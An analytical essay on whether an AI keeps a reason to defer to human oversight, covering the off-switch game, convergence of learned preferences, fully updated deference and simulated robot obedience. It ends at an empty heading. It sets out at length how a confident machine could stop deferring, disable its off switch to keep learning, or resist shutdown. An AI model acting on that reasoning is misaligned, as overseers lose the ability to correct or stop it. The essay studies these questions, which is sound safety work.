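# Does an AI Still Have Reason to Defer Once It Has Learned a Person's Expertise?

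## The off-switch game and three meanings of "expertise"

An AI system defers to a person when it lets that person's decision settle what happens next, including a decision to switch the system off. AI safety researchers study deference because a system with almost any goal has some reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve anything while off. One proposed remedy is to build the system to pursue whatever the person wants but leave it unsure what that is. The person's decision to switch it off then counts as evidence that switching it off was right.

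This remedy may not last. A machine that works beside a doctor for years will learn a great deal about her, and it has no need to ask about things it already knows, so its reason to defer might run out. That depends on whether her next verdict can still change which action is best, given what the machine has learned about her and what it can see for itself. The standard model of deference for answering this question is the off-switch game.

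### Three moves and their payoffs

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an assistance game, in which a machine and a person share one payoff but only the person knows the goal that determines it. The machine can take one action, which is worth some amount U to the person, positive or negative. Switching off is worth 0. The machine moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

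| Machine's move | Payoff if the person would allow | Payoff if the person would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |

A machine that waits is ceding control: the verdict decides, whatever the machine then believes. To see what this is worth, suppose the machine has a probability distribution over U, and write π(U) for the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The incentive to defer, D, is

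D = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

E is an average over the machine's beliefs. The first term is the value of waiting, in which U counts only to the extent that the person lets the action through. The second is the best the machine can do alone, by acting if U is positive on average and switching off otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write D as a capital delta.

Now suppose the person is perfectly rational and allows the action exactly when U is not negative. Waiting then earns the average of U with every bad case replaced by a zero. That average cannot be lower than E[U], which includes the bad cases at full cost, and it cannot be lower than 0 either. So D is never negative. The main theorem of the paper adds that D is strictly positive whenever the machine gives some probability to U being above zero and some to its being below. The subtraction also yields the exact size:

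D = min( E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0), E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0) ).

Deferring to a person helps a machine inclined to act avoid the losses that a veto would prevent, and helps a machine inclined to switch off gain the benefits that permission would allow.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and its beliefs about U are spread evenly from −40 to 60. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the hotel is worth 30 on average when she does, so asking is worth 18. D is therefore 8, which is the 40% chance of a bad booking times its average loss of 20. If Rob's beliefs instead run from −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel, and asking is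 worth only slightly more than booking outright (40.5 versus 40).

All of this relies on a link between the verdict and U. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would give a blend of U and 0, and no blend beats the better of its two ingredients. Being switched off by such a person would be like being struck by lightning. Real people fall somewhere in between, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model them as noisily rational: they choose better options more often, with mistakes more likely when little is at stake. The probability of permission becomes 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β near zero means near-perfect judgment and a very large β means a coin toss. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

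D = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the chance of permission rises as U rises, and C is the event that the person overrides what the machine would have done alone. The first term is the benefit of the person's sensitivity to U, scaled by how unsure the machine is. It offsets the second term, which is the loss those overrides would cause if they were random. D can now be negative, which happens when the machine is confident and the person is unreliable. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

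A machine certain of U should cede control only to a perfectly rational person. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reach much the same conclusion in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, about a machine that estimates a person's tastes from a list of her choices. They ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices, and compared several estimation methods. The machine that kept a single best estimate of her utility, with no measure of uncertainty, never deferred.

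### What free information is worth

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their argument exactly analogous to a theorem about the value of information. According to the theorem, someone who can make a free observation before choosing an act expects to do at least as well by making it as by choosing without it. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

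To prove this, let g(k, j) be the utility a person expects from act j if the observation has result k, multiplied by the probability of k. If she does not look, she has to pick one act for all results, so the most she can expect is maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j). If she looks, she can pick the best act for each result, and expects Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j). The second total cannot be smaller, because she can still choose the same act every time.

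Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* that it is strictly larger when there is some chance that the information will affect the decision. An observation that would leave the choice the same whatever it revealed has no value for that choice, even if it teaches the observer a lot about other things. The same condition applies to a machine listening to an expert.

The theorem assumes that observing something does not change it. Skyrms illustrates a violation with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who is supposed to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it is. The chooser must also be certain that she will update her beliefs by conditionalization (replacing her old probabilities with her probabilities given the evidence) and then pick the act that looks best. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds that the states of the world must be independent of the agent's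 acts, which can fail in games. The basic off-switch game meets this condition because U is settled before the machine moves and the person's policy responds only to U.

### Hearing a verdict and being bound by it

The analogy still has a gap, because Good's theorem describes someone who learns something and then chooses freely, while the waiting machine has to stop if the person says stop. The theorem covers consulting, which means hearing the person's verdict and then deciding for oneself. Consulting never has negative value, as long as the theorem's assumptions hold and asking has no drawbacks of its own. There is no such guarantee for ceding control. If the person is perfectly rational, the two have the same value, because a machine that only consulted her would follow her verdict anyway.

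Philosophers sometimes use "deference" for something broader than either. *Deference done better* proposes that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with her opinions instead of your own. The off-switch game concerns one decision at a time, and a person can merit control over one proposal but not the next.

Neth uses the gap to object that a machine may not learn our actual preferences. Speech recognition can garble a yes into a no. Alice might also be lying, or deceiving herself. Take the version in which Rob is 90% sure of the hotel, and suppose Alice's verdict is misleading with probability ε whichever way her preference goes. Ceding control is then worth

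0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

against 40 for booking outright. Once ε passes about 1.2%, Rob does better not to cede. At 2%, ceding is worth 39.68.

Consulting at the same 2% error rate is worth exactly 40. If Rob hears a no, its probability that Alice would like the hotel drops from 90% to about 16%. But a hotel she likes is worth 45 on average and one she dislikes is worth −5, so booking still has a positive expected value. Rob therefore books whatever Alice says, even though it learns a lot about her preference from her answer.

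Neth grants that Rob is rational given its own beliefs, and one might add that a machine ought not to obey a verdict it has good reason to think mistaken. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers who could not write down the right goal could rely on the machine to defer. Neth worries that if deference now depends on the machine's prior (its probabilities before the evidence), designers have to get the prior right, which is presumably about as hard as writing down the right goal. This is the strongest part of his case, and it does not rest on the 1.2% figure, because at any error rate above zero, Rob would refuse to cede if it were confident enough about the hotel.

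His other objection is that a machine may not value learning at all, and so may have no reason to consult anyone. Good's theorem assumes a chooser who maximizes expected utility, but some decision rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes. A machine that follows such a rule can prefer to avoid free evidence because the evidence might be misleading. A machine whose beliefs are ranges of probabilities rather than single numbers can also prefer to avoid it. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's theorem fails for such beliefs under the plausible decision theories. Exact conditionalization is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic machine should allow for some chance that it will update wrongly. According to Neth, however small that chance is, there is some situation in which refusing free information is the better choice.

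These points remove a guarantee, but they don't show how often a machine would refuse to listen. They also concern the machine's design, so they apply equally to an expert the machine met yesterday and one it has watched for ten years. We therefore lose little by assuming that the machine reasons ideally when we ask how learning about a person affects deference. But we can't ignore the possibility that the person's verdict is misleading, because the person's reliability is one of the things the machine learns.

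### A model with two numbers

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) replaces the noisily rational person with one who picks the better option with a given probability. This approach becomes simple if the action is worth either +1 or −1. Let p be the machine's probability, before it hears the person's verdict, that the action is good. Let q be the person's skill, the probability that her verdict is right, and assume it is the same for good and bad actions.

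If the machine cedes control, it earns +1 when the action is good and she allows it, which has probability pq. It loses 1 when the action is bad and she allows it, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). In all other cases she stops the action and the payoff is 0. Ceding is therefore worth

pq − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − 1.

Acting alone is worth max(2p − 1, 0), since the machine acts if p is above one half and otherwise switches off. Subtracting gives

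D = q − max(p, 1 − p).

The term max(p, 1 − p) is the probability that the machine's best guess is right, so D is the person's chance of being right minus the machine's. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, ceding is worth 0.5 and acting alone is worth 0.4, so D = 0.1.

| p | q | Ceding control | Machine alone | Consulting | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
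| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

Bayes' rule explains the consulting column. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, a verdict of "stop" lowers the probability that the action is good from 0.7 to about 0.37, so a machine that was about to act would now hold back. With p = 0.9 and the same person, "stop" lowers it only to about 0.69, and a machine free to choose would go ahead. As long as the person is right at least half the time, D is positive exactly when her verdict can change the machine's best action. (If she is wrong more often than right, a consulting machine can profit by doing the opposite of what she says, while ceding to her remains a bad idea.)

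How accurate Alice must be depends on the stakes. Rob was 90% sure of the hotel, so with payoffs of +1 and −1 it should defer to anyone who is right more than 90% of the time. If the average gain is 45 and the average loss is 5, Alice has to be right about 98.8% of the time. The number q has to be how often her verdicts are right in cases that look to the machine like the present one, and her overall record may be a poor guide to that.

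### The rule, the skill level and the private cue

The claim that a machine has learned a person's expertise can mean several things. Suppose a hospital system proposes to send a patient home, and a doctor can allow or stop the discharge.

The machine might learn her rule, meaning how she turns facts the machine can see into a verdict. For example, she might stop every discharge when the patient has a temperature above 38 degrees and lives alone. A machine that knew the full rule could predict her verdict, at least when she relies on nothing else.

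It might instead learn her skill level, which is q in the small model. A machine can learn that a doctor is right eight times in ten without being able to predict what she will say about the next patient, and it can predict every verdict she gives without having learned whether those verdicts are correct.

The machine might instead learn what she has noticed about this patient, such as a greyness in the face that nobody entered in the record. This is a private cue, something the person observes in the case at hand and the machine does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that a machine with perfect knowledge of a person's utility function could still choose disastrously because it lacks a key piece of information that she has. Their main model does not address this. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the original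 game also assumes the person knows everything the machine knows, and it develops a version in which each side receives its own observations of the situation.

Game theorists use the word "type" for a hidden fact about a player, drawn once and then fixed, which the player knows or embodies and others must infer. In the original off-switch game, the person's type is U. Benavoli and colleagues use a wider type that covers both her taste and how bounded her rationality is. A doctor's rule or skill level can also be a type in this sense, as long as she does not change. The greyness she saw in a patient this morning is not a type, because what she observes changes with each patient and each day.

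## A fixed rule that the machine can learn

Suppose the hospital system proposes discharges every day for five years, and the same doctor judges each one by a fixed rule. After enough verdicts, the system can tell from a patient's record what her rule requires. Her next verdict then can't change which action is best, so the system no longer has a reason to let her decide.

This is the convergence argument. The formal papers on the off-switch game come close to it but don't make it, because they study a single decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Benavoli and colleagues, and Garber and colleagues all leave repeated decisions to future work. Researchers have mostly debated the argument in a wiki article, blog posts and the comments on them, often without stating its premises.

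### What the argument assumes

The argument needs four premises:

1. The rule is fixed. Apart from random slips, the doctor treats the same visible facts in the same way on the first day and the last.
2. The true rule is among those the machine considers, which means that the machine gives it some probability above zero at the start.
3. Verdicts distinguish the rules. If two rules call for different actions, cases keep turning up in which they make the doctor's verdict more or less likely.
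4. The rule and the visible facts together settle which action is best.

Because the doctor's rule is fixed, a verdict from three years ago is as useful for learning it as one from this morning, and the machine's knowledge only accumulates. If the doctor's standards changed over time, old verdicts would become less reliable evidence of the current standards, and the machine would always have more to learn.

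The true rule has to be on the list because Bayes' theorem updates each rule's probability by multiplying it, so a rule that starts at zero stays at zero. A machine that leaves out the true rule will usually settle on the wrong rule that best predicts the verdicts, and it can give that rule a probability close to 1.

To see why the verdicts must distinguish the rules, compare two candidates, A and B. After n verdicts,

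odds of A against B = prior odds × the product, over all n verdicts, of Pr(verdict | A) / Pr(verdict | B).

If A is the true rule, the logarithm of each factor is positive on average whenever A and B give the verdict different probabilities. The odds in favour of A therefore tend to grow exponentially with the number of informative cases. If A and B always give the verdict the same probability, every factor is 1 and the machine can never learn which is true by watching. Some rules differ only for, say, patients with a rare disease. A machine may go years without telling them apart, which makes no difference until such a patient arrives. The doctor's verdict can then change the best action again, even if the machine has had no reason to defer about anyone else for years.

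Under these premises, the posterior concentrates on the true rule. The machine can get from that rule to the best action only if the doctor is not relying on a private cue, such as the greyness in a patient's face, and the machine knows how her rule relates to what is good for patients.

A machine that has learned only the doctor's skill level does not meet this last requirement. Suppose every new patient looks to the machine like a 70% case (p = 0.7), and the doctor's skill is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9. Her average skill is 0.75, so D starts at 0.05. If the machine then learns that her skill is 0.9, D rises to 0.2 and stays there as long as such patients keep coming. Learning a fixed fact about a person can therefore strengthen the reason to defer to her. The convergence argument applies when the machine learns what she knows, not when it learns only how good she is.

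Garber and colleagues prove a theorem that applies once convergence is complete. They call a party's observations redundant if they add nothing about the situation to what the other party already observes. If the person's observations are redundant, there is an optimal way to play the game in which the machine never waits for her. In the original off-switch game, her only advantage is that she observes her own type, so she loses that advantage once the machine has learned her type. She would also lose it if she could tell the machine everything she observes, and Garber and colleagues show that the machine need never defer in that case either. It may still defer, and waiting for her does no harm when she is rational and knows as much as the machine.

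### One unknown, learned from verdicts

The small model, in which an action is worth either +1 or −1, illustrates convergence. Suppose one kind of patient comes in every day, and discharging such patients is either always good or always bad. The doctor's rule gives the right answer, but she misapplies it one time in ten, independently each day, so q = 0.9. The machine starts at p = 0.5. It never finds out how the patients fare, so it can learn only from her verdicts.

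Each "allow" multiplies the odds that discharge is good by 0.9/0.1, or 9. They go from 1:1 to 9:1 to 81:1.

| Verdicts heard so far | p | Machine alone | Ceding control | Consulting | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One "allow" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Two "allows" | 0.988 | 0.976 | 0.888 | 0.976 | −0.088 |
| Three "allows" | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.899 | 0.997 | −0.099 |

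At first the machine has a strong reason to cede control, but that reason disappears after one favourable verdict. After two, ceding control leaves it about 0.09 worse off. D then approaches −0.1, because a machine that has learned the answer but still obeys the doctor loses 1 each time she makes a mistake.

The advantage of consulting over acting alone also starts at 0.4, but it falls only to zero. After two "allows", a "stop" lowers the odds from 81:1 to 9:1, so a machine that consults still goes ahead.

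Although one more verdict from the doctor is worth zero, the machine can still learn from a batch of them. Three more verdicts are worth about 0.008, because they might all be "stops", which would change its decision even after two "allows". No batch, however large, could be worth more than 1 − p, which is about 0.012.

Conflicting verdicts can also restore the incentive to defer, because an "allow" and a "stop" cancel out, returning p to 0.5 and D to 0.4. But this quickly becomes unlikely, and after two "allows" the chance that p ever returns to 0.5 is 1 in 41. If the machine keeps hearing verdicts indefinitely and gives up nothing to hear them, the expected number of times D is positive is only 1.25, counting the first.

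These figures depend on the doctor's slips being independent. If she had misjudged this kind of patient, she would give the same wrong verdict every day, and the machine would learn nothing from the second one. It would stay at p = 0.9, and D would stay at zero.

### How fast the incentive fades

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot D for a machine whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution and a person who is perfectly rational. In all their curves, D falls to zero as the machine's uncertainty shrinks, but they do not give a rate. The rates below were calculated for this report from their formula, with enough working shown for a reader to check them.

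With a perfectly rational person, D is the smaller of two quantities: the average gain from good cases, G, and the average loss from bad ones, L, each weighted by how likely those cases are. Their sum G + L is the average size of U, written E|U|, and their difference G − L is the mean μ. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them, so

D = ½(E|U| − |μ|).

The average size of a quantity cannot exceed the square root of its average square, which here is σ² + μ². This gives

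D ≤ ½(√(σ² + μ²) − |μ|),

whatever the shape of the machine's beliefs. When μ is zero, the limit is σ/2. When μ is not zero, D is also at most σ²/(4|μ|), so halving the machine's uncertainty cuts this limit to a quarter.

The incentive D can be far smaller than the bound when few bad cases remain. In the hotel example, when Rob's beliefs about Alice's payoff run from −40 to 60, the bound is 10.3 and D is 8. When they run from −10 to 90, the bound is 4.7 and D is only 0.5.

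Normal beliefs allow an exact figure. If φ is the standard normal density and Φ the corresponding cumulative probability, then

D = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ).

Suppose the machine's belief about U starts with mean 0 and variance 1, and the machine then takes readings of U, each with an independent random error of variance 1. The readings might be Alice's comments on similar hotels, but not her verdict on this hotel, which would reveal the sign of U at once because she is perfectly rational. After n readings the posterior variance is 1/(n + 1), so 99 readings reduce σ from 1 to 0.1.

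If the posterior mean is still 0 after those readings, D has fallen from 0.399 to 0.040. The hotel is still equally likely to be a good or a bad choice, but a wrong decision would probably matter less. If the posterior mean is 0.5, D is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. A posterior mean away from zero is much more typical, since there is only about an 8% chance that it will lie within 0.1 of zero.

An incentive of five billionths is still positive, so a machine facing a perfectly rational person would still wait for her, but even a small error rate would outweigh it. Suppose she is noisily rational with β = 0.1, so she wrongly stops an action worth 0.5 about once in 150 times. With a posterior mean of 0.5 and σ = 0.1, D is about −0.004. The loss from her mistakes is roughly 800,000 times the gain from deferring to a perfectly rational person.

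So far the machine has faced the same decision repeatedly. Real work applies a fixed rule to new cases, which makes D fall more slowly. Suppose the doctor's rule is a fixed tolerance for risk, θ, and each patient has a visible risk score r, so that a discharge is worth θ − r. The machine knows every patient's r and gets one noisy reading of θ from each case. The doctor's view matters only for patients near the threshold. Over n cases, the machine's uncertainty about θ shrinks like 1/√n. The share of patients who are close calls and the value of D in a close call shrink at the same rate, so the average of D over all patients falls like 1/n.

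If the risk scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2 and the threshold is well inside that range, the average of D is about 1/(8(n + 1)), again for a perfectly rational doctor. After 99 readings it is 0.00125. The sum of these averages grows like (ln n)/8. Her verdicts on patients 100 to 1,000 are worth about 0.29 in total, as are her verdicts on the next 9,000. The sum has no upper limit, so the doctor always has something left to offer, but the cases in which she matters become rarer and rarer.

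The total can also be finite. A machine choosing between two equally likely rules has exactly one bit to learn, however many verdicts it hears. *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that designers should watch how much the machine still expects to learn. A machine can be very unsure of its goal and still act boldly if it expects no future observation to change its mind. It then behaves as if its goal were the probability-weighted average of the goals it considers possible. Designers who want a cautious machine would have to keep it expecting to learn more, and the post warns that the expected gain in information goes to zero fairly quickly.

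### A machine that foresees its own learning

A machine that plans ahead may stop deferring before its incentive to defer has faded. If it knows today that it will understand the person's goal next year, it can evaluate whether it would do better to keep itself running until then. This is the argument from fully updated deference. Its main statement is the Arbital wiki article *Problem of fully updated deference*, which sets out the position of the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

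The article describes a machine that assigns a probability of one third to each of three possible goals, U₁, U₂ and U₃. No single outcome scores well on all three. The machine believes that people know which goal is right, at least in the sense that what they do when left alone scores fairly well on it. When it starts to pursue U₁ and sees its programmers walking towards the off switch, it concludes that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ equally likely.

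At this point the machine could carry on with U₁, switch to U₂, switch to U₃, look for a compromise between U₂ and U₃, or let itself be shut down. Shutting down is better than the compromise if people, who know the true goal, would do better on it than the compromise does, even if they are less capable than the machine. Suppose the compromise scores 0.5 on whichever goal is true, people would score 0.6, and the machine could score 1 if it knew the goal. Then shutting down is the best of the five options.

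Whether the machine has reason to defer depends largely on how badly a compromise between the remaining goals would score. If the two remaining goals were making paperclips and making staples, a universe filled half with each would probably score higher on average than anything people would do. Deference requires a wide range of conflicting goals, a condition Arbital grants is realistic.

Yudkowsky objects that the machine has a sixth option. It can avoid being shut down, gather evidence until it identifies the right goal, and then pursue that goal. In the example, this scores 1, against 0.6 for shutting down. The people had an advantage only because they had information the machine lacked, and the machine can get that information from them without giving up control.

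*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a 2022 blog post, gives a cruder version, in which a machine's goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It does not know the colour, so it has some reason to defer to people, who will at least get the colour right. But it could also ask them, and once they answered "red", they would know nothing else relevant to its goal.

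In the small model, whether the machine should cede control now or learn first depends on how patient it is. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, ceding control now is worth p + q − 1 = 0.3. If the machine first learned for certain whether the action was good, it would act in the good half of cases and hold back in the rest, which is worth 0.5. Because that value comes later, it is worth only 0.5 times a discount factor between 0 and 1 today. Learning first is better if the factor exceeds 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. A machine that discounts the future by 1% a day would accept a delay of up to 50 days.

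The machine does not need to learn everything, either. Acting on the majority of three independent verdicts is worth 0.396, so the machine would prefer to wait for two more verdicts if the delay reduced that value by less than about 24%. Waiting is careful and harmless by itself, but it becomes a safety problem when someone wants to switch the machine off in the meantime and the machine has a reason to prevent them.

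Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated this. In their model, the person's verdict is the machine's only source of information about the goal, which they call an important limitation. They write that if the machine has other sources, it may have an incentive to disable its off switch, gather the information, and only then decide whether to act. Their theorem holds for the three moves in their game, which do not include the sixth option.

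Arbital goes further and claims that a sufficiently intelligent machine will behave from the start as though it had already finished learning, because if we can predict that it will eventually want to run things without interference, the machine can predict this too. This is right only about the part of the plan that involves staying switched on. Staying on is useful whichever way the evidence points, so the machine can work that out on the first day. But a machine at p = 0.5 can't act now on a conclusion it hasn't reached, because it doesn't know which way the evidence will point.

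### Does watching need permission?

Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, answers Yudkowsky in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which includes an exchange between the two. He points out that the machine in the off-switch game can propose any action, including "keep observing". In his view, the machine should ask before it keeps observing if doing so might cause harm, for instance because it is blocking a railway line or using scarce resources. He sees no problem with observing that is guaranteed to be harmless.

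One way to test this reply is to treat the whole plan of staying on, learning and then acting as a single proposal. In the example with q = 0.8, ignoring the delay, the plan is worth 1 if the action is good and 0 if it is bad, because the machine will learn that the action is bad and not take it. By the machine's estimate, then, the plan can never do harm. A person who stopped it could only be making a mistake, so D for the plan is at most zero, and it is negative if she ever makes that mistake.

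Russell's reply therefore works only if the machine gives some probability to its plan going wrong. The plan could go wrong because watching does damage in itself, or because the machine comes to believe the wrong thing. A machine that is certain its list contains the true rule, and that enough evidence will identify it, rules out the second possibility. Even a machine with some doubt should cede control only to a good judge. If it gives a 5% chance that the plan will do as much harm as it would otherwise do good, the judge must be right about such plans more than 95% of the time.

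Yudkowsky's own answer is that a machine can act before it is certain. It stops investigating when it no longer expects further evidence to resolve its remaining doubts, or when that evidence isn't worth gathering. Since it can foresee reaching that point, it has a reason to protect itself until then.

Arbital argues that designers would also undermine deference if they tried to block the sixth option by making the machine believe it will never find out which goal is right. The machine defers because it thinks people behave differently depending on which goal is right. If they do, it can learn the goal by watching them. Otherwise, their behaviour must be about equally good for all the remaining goals, and the machine can probably find something better for all of them. If the machine's doubts have no connection with human behaviour, it has no reason to defer and will pursue the average of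 the goals.

This dilemma seems sound for a goal that stays the same, because the machine can collect the information that makes a verdict worth obeying and use it later. It is less clear that the dilemma applies when a person makes a new observation in every case, because the machine may have learned nothing from yesterday's verdict about what she has noticed today.

Arbital suggests only one solution, and does so tentatively. The machine would have to believe that whatever it concludes about its goal will be wrong, even after allowing for this belief, with shutting down as the one exception. The article compares this with a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Some decision theories can represent this situation, but the article offers no design based on one.

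### Whether the lost incentive matters

Many people who accept the convergence argument don't think it describes a danger. If the machine has learned the doctor's rule correctly and its probabilities are accurate, a negative D means that obeying her would be worse for patients on average. In *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, a 2022 post about assistance games, Freedman and Gleave say more cautiously that losing the incentive may be acceptable if the machine has learned a person's preferences perfectly. A comment under *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* calls such a machine "aligned but not corrigible", meaning that its goals are right but it would not let anyone correct it or switch it off.

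According to the same discussion, the machine also needn't learn everything. A household robot that never works out the ideal cleaning schedule is fine as long as it cleans fairly regularly. By this standard, the machine only has to converge on a rule that leads to good actions, which is easier than finding the exact rule.

Defenders of the approach can extend this argument to a machine that has the true goal on its list but resists being shut down because it expects to serve people better by staying on. If the machine is correct, shutting it down would be a mistake by the people's own standards. If it is incorrect, its prior or its reasoning is faulty, and such a fault could ruin almost any design. On this view, fully updated deference is a symptom of a bad prior rather than a separate problem.

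This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a machine should obey for ever, whatever it has learned. But it assumes that the prior will lead the machine to the right goal, and doubt about that is the main reason for having an off switch. As Arbital points out, designers who were sure of the prior could start the machine and leave it alone. They want a switch because they think the prior may be wrong, or because they doubt that human behaviour contains enough information to identify what people value. The machine can become certain even if its answer is wrong.

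In the small model, after two "allows", the machine gives discharge a probability of 0.988, so it calculates D = 0.9 − 0.988 = −0.088. Suppose its designers think that its list of rules may be incomplete, and that it is right only 85% of the time when it reports this much confidence. They get D = 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05, so they would like the doctor to decide. The designers use the same formula and the same figure for the doctor's skill as the machine does, but a lower estimate of the machine's reliability, and the machine acts on its own estimate. The designers should want the doctor to keep control whenever they think the machine is wrong in more than 10% of such cases.

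Russell thinks that Yudkowsky's examples of such errors depend on an absurd prior. A machine could become certain that people want paperclips only if its designers had given every goal that doesn't involve paperclips a probability of zero. He recommends starting from a weak prior, which spreads probability widely, and letting it converge gradually. He also argues that small errors are tolerable. If the machine's goal differs from the true one by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve on their own.

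Whether this is right depends on what "0.1% different" means. If both goals score outcomes from 0 to 1 and never differ by more than 0.001 on any outcome, then the best outcome under the machine's goal scores within 0.002 of the maximum on the true goal. The machine's goal may overrate the outcome it ranks highest by 0.001 and underrate the true best outcome by 0.001. This supports Russell to within a factor of two. But a goal might also be 0.1% different because it omits one of a thousand things people care about. A machine that pursues such a goal hard enough could sacrifice the missing thing completely, and if that thing were human freedom, people might lose nearly everything they value.

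Yudkowsky expects errors of this second kind. He says any learning rule we now know how to write would leave the machine with an average goal far from true human values by the time it stopped looking for evidence. This is a prediction about priors that nobody has built, and neither he nor Russell offers a test of it in the exchange. The post concludes that they disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing could correct. That seems right, and it makes the second premise, that the true rule is on the list, the most important one.

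Some optimism may be justified even if convergence would eventually go wrong. The machine may take a long time to converge, and while it is still learning it may be useful and safe for long enough to matter. Research on human judgment could also improve as fast as the machines do, so that designers always have a prior good enough for the current machines. And some mistakes are hard to imagine in a machine that has learned much at all, such as missing that people don't want to be killed, because the evidence for that is overwhelming.

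A very patient machine would also learn carefully. If it expected to act for a billion years, spending the first thousand on study would take up a millionth of its time, which would be worthwhile if the study had a better than one in a million chance of doubling the value of everything afterwards. But patience also increases what a machine gains by staying switched on until it has learned enough, as seen earlier with the discount factor of 0.6. The machine most likely to study human values thoroughly would therefore also lose the most if it were shut down before it finished.

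A machine that knows the rule can also have reason to listen because the person may catch its mistakes. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) analyses machines that treat their goal as settled, and argues that for almost any such goal a standing human veto lowers how much the machine can expect to achieve. A goal counts as settled only if the machine expects the veto to give it no evidence about the goal and to correct none of its errors in pursuing it. A hospital system might know the doctor's rule perfectly and still misread a record or mix up two patients. If her "stop" sometimes catches such errors, it can still change which action is best, so learning her rule has not made her redundant. Clark says that researchers dispute how common settled goals are in real systems, and that nobody has tested whether systems treat their own competence as settled.

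## Simulated robots that learn from a person's orders

One way to test the convergence argument is to simulate a robot that learns from a person and count how often it obeys her. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) ran an early version of this test in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. They also tested robots whose list of possible goals leaves out the true one.

In each round of the game, the robot can take one of ten actions. Each action has ten features, which are numbers the robot can see, and the action's value to the person is a weighted sum of those numbers. If the robot is Rob and the actions are booking different hotels, the features might include price, quiet and distance from the station, and the weights are how much Alice cares about each. Her weights never change, and only she knows them. She orders Rob to book one of the ten hotels, Rob books whichever one it calculates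 to be best, and the next round has ten new hotels.

The simulation draws the weights and features from standard normal distributions. Alice is noisily rational, meaning her chance of ordering a hotel is proportional to exp(value/β), with β = 2. In a rough calculation from these settings, the best of the ten hotels is worth about 4.7 on average, the one she orders about 3.3, and one picked at random 0. She orders the best one a little under half the time.

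Rob estimates her weights from all her orders so far, including the current one, and books the hotel that scores highest on that estimate. In the simulations, it uses the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the weights that make her orders most probable.

Milli and colleagues measure the robot's obedience, which is the probability that it takes the action the person ordered. They also measure its autonomy advantage, A, which is the expected reward from the robot's choice minus the expected reward from following the order.

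Rob hears the order before deciding, so A is the value of consulting minus the value of ceding control. D is the value of ceding control minus the value of acting without hearing the order. With the doctor who was right nine times in ten, two "allow" orders changed D from 0.4 to −0.088 and A from 0 to 0.088.

### Obedience falls as the robot learns

The first theorem shows that the best possible robot acts on the average of the weights it considers possible, and that its A is at least zero in every round, for the same reason that free information never has negative value. But A is zero whenever the robot obeys, so it has to disobey sometimes to do better than the person's orders.

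The second theorem describes the long run. If the robot's estimate is consistent, meaning that the probability that it is correct approaches 1 as orders accumulate, then A approaches its maximum, which is the average gap between the best action and the one the person orders. Obedience approaches the probability that the person's order is optimal. Once Rob knows the weights, it books the best hotel every time, so it follows Alice's order only when she chose the best one.

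In the simulations, too, obedience falls over time while A rises. With the settings above, obedience should end a little under one half and A at about 1.4. When the person is more erratic, the robot can gain more in the end, but it takes longer because the orders are weaker evidence.

Always obeying also has a downside. *When Robots Say No* (2025) compares simulated robots that receive commands, some of them unsafe. A robot that always complied had an unsafe rate of 70.2% over 100 episodes, compared with 0.5% for one that was trained by trial and error and refused about 19 commands per episode. The paper compares only finished policies, so it doesn't test whether a robot refuses more as it gets to know a person.

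### A perfectly rational person

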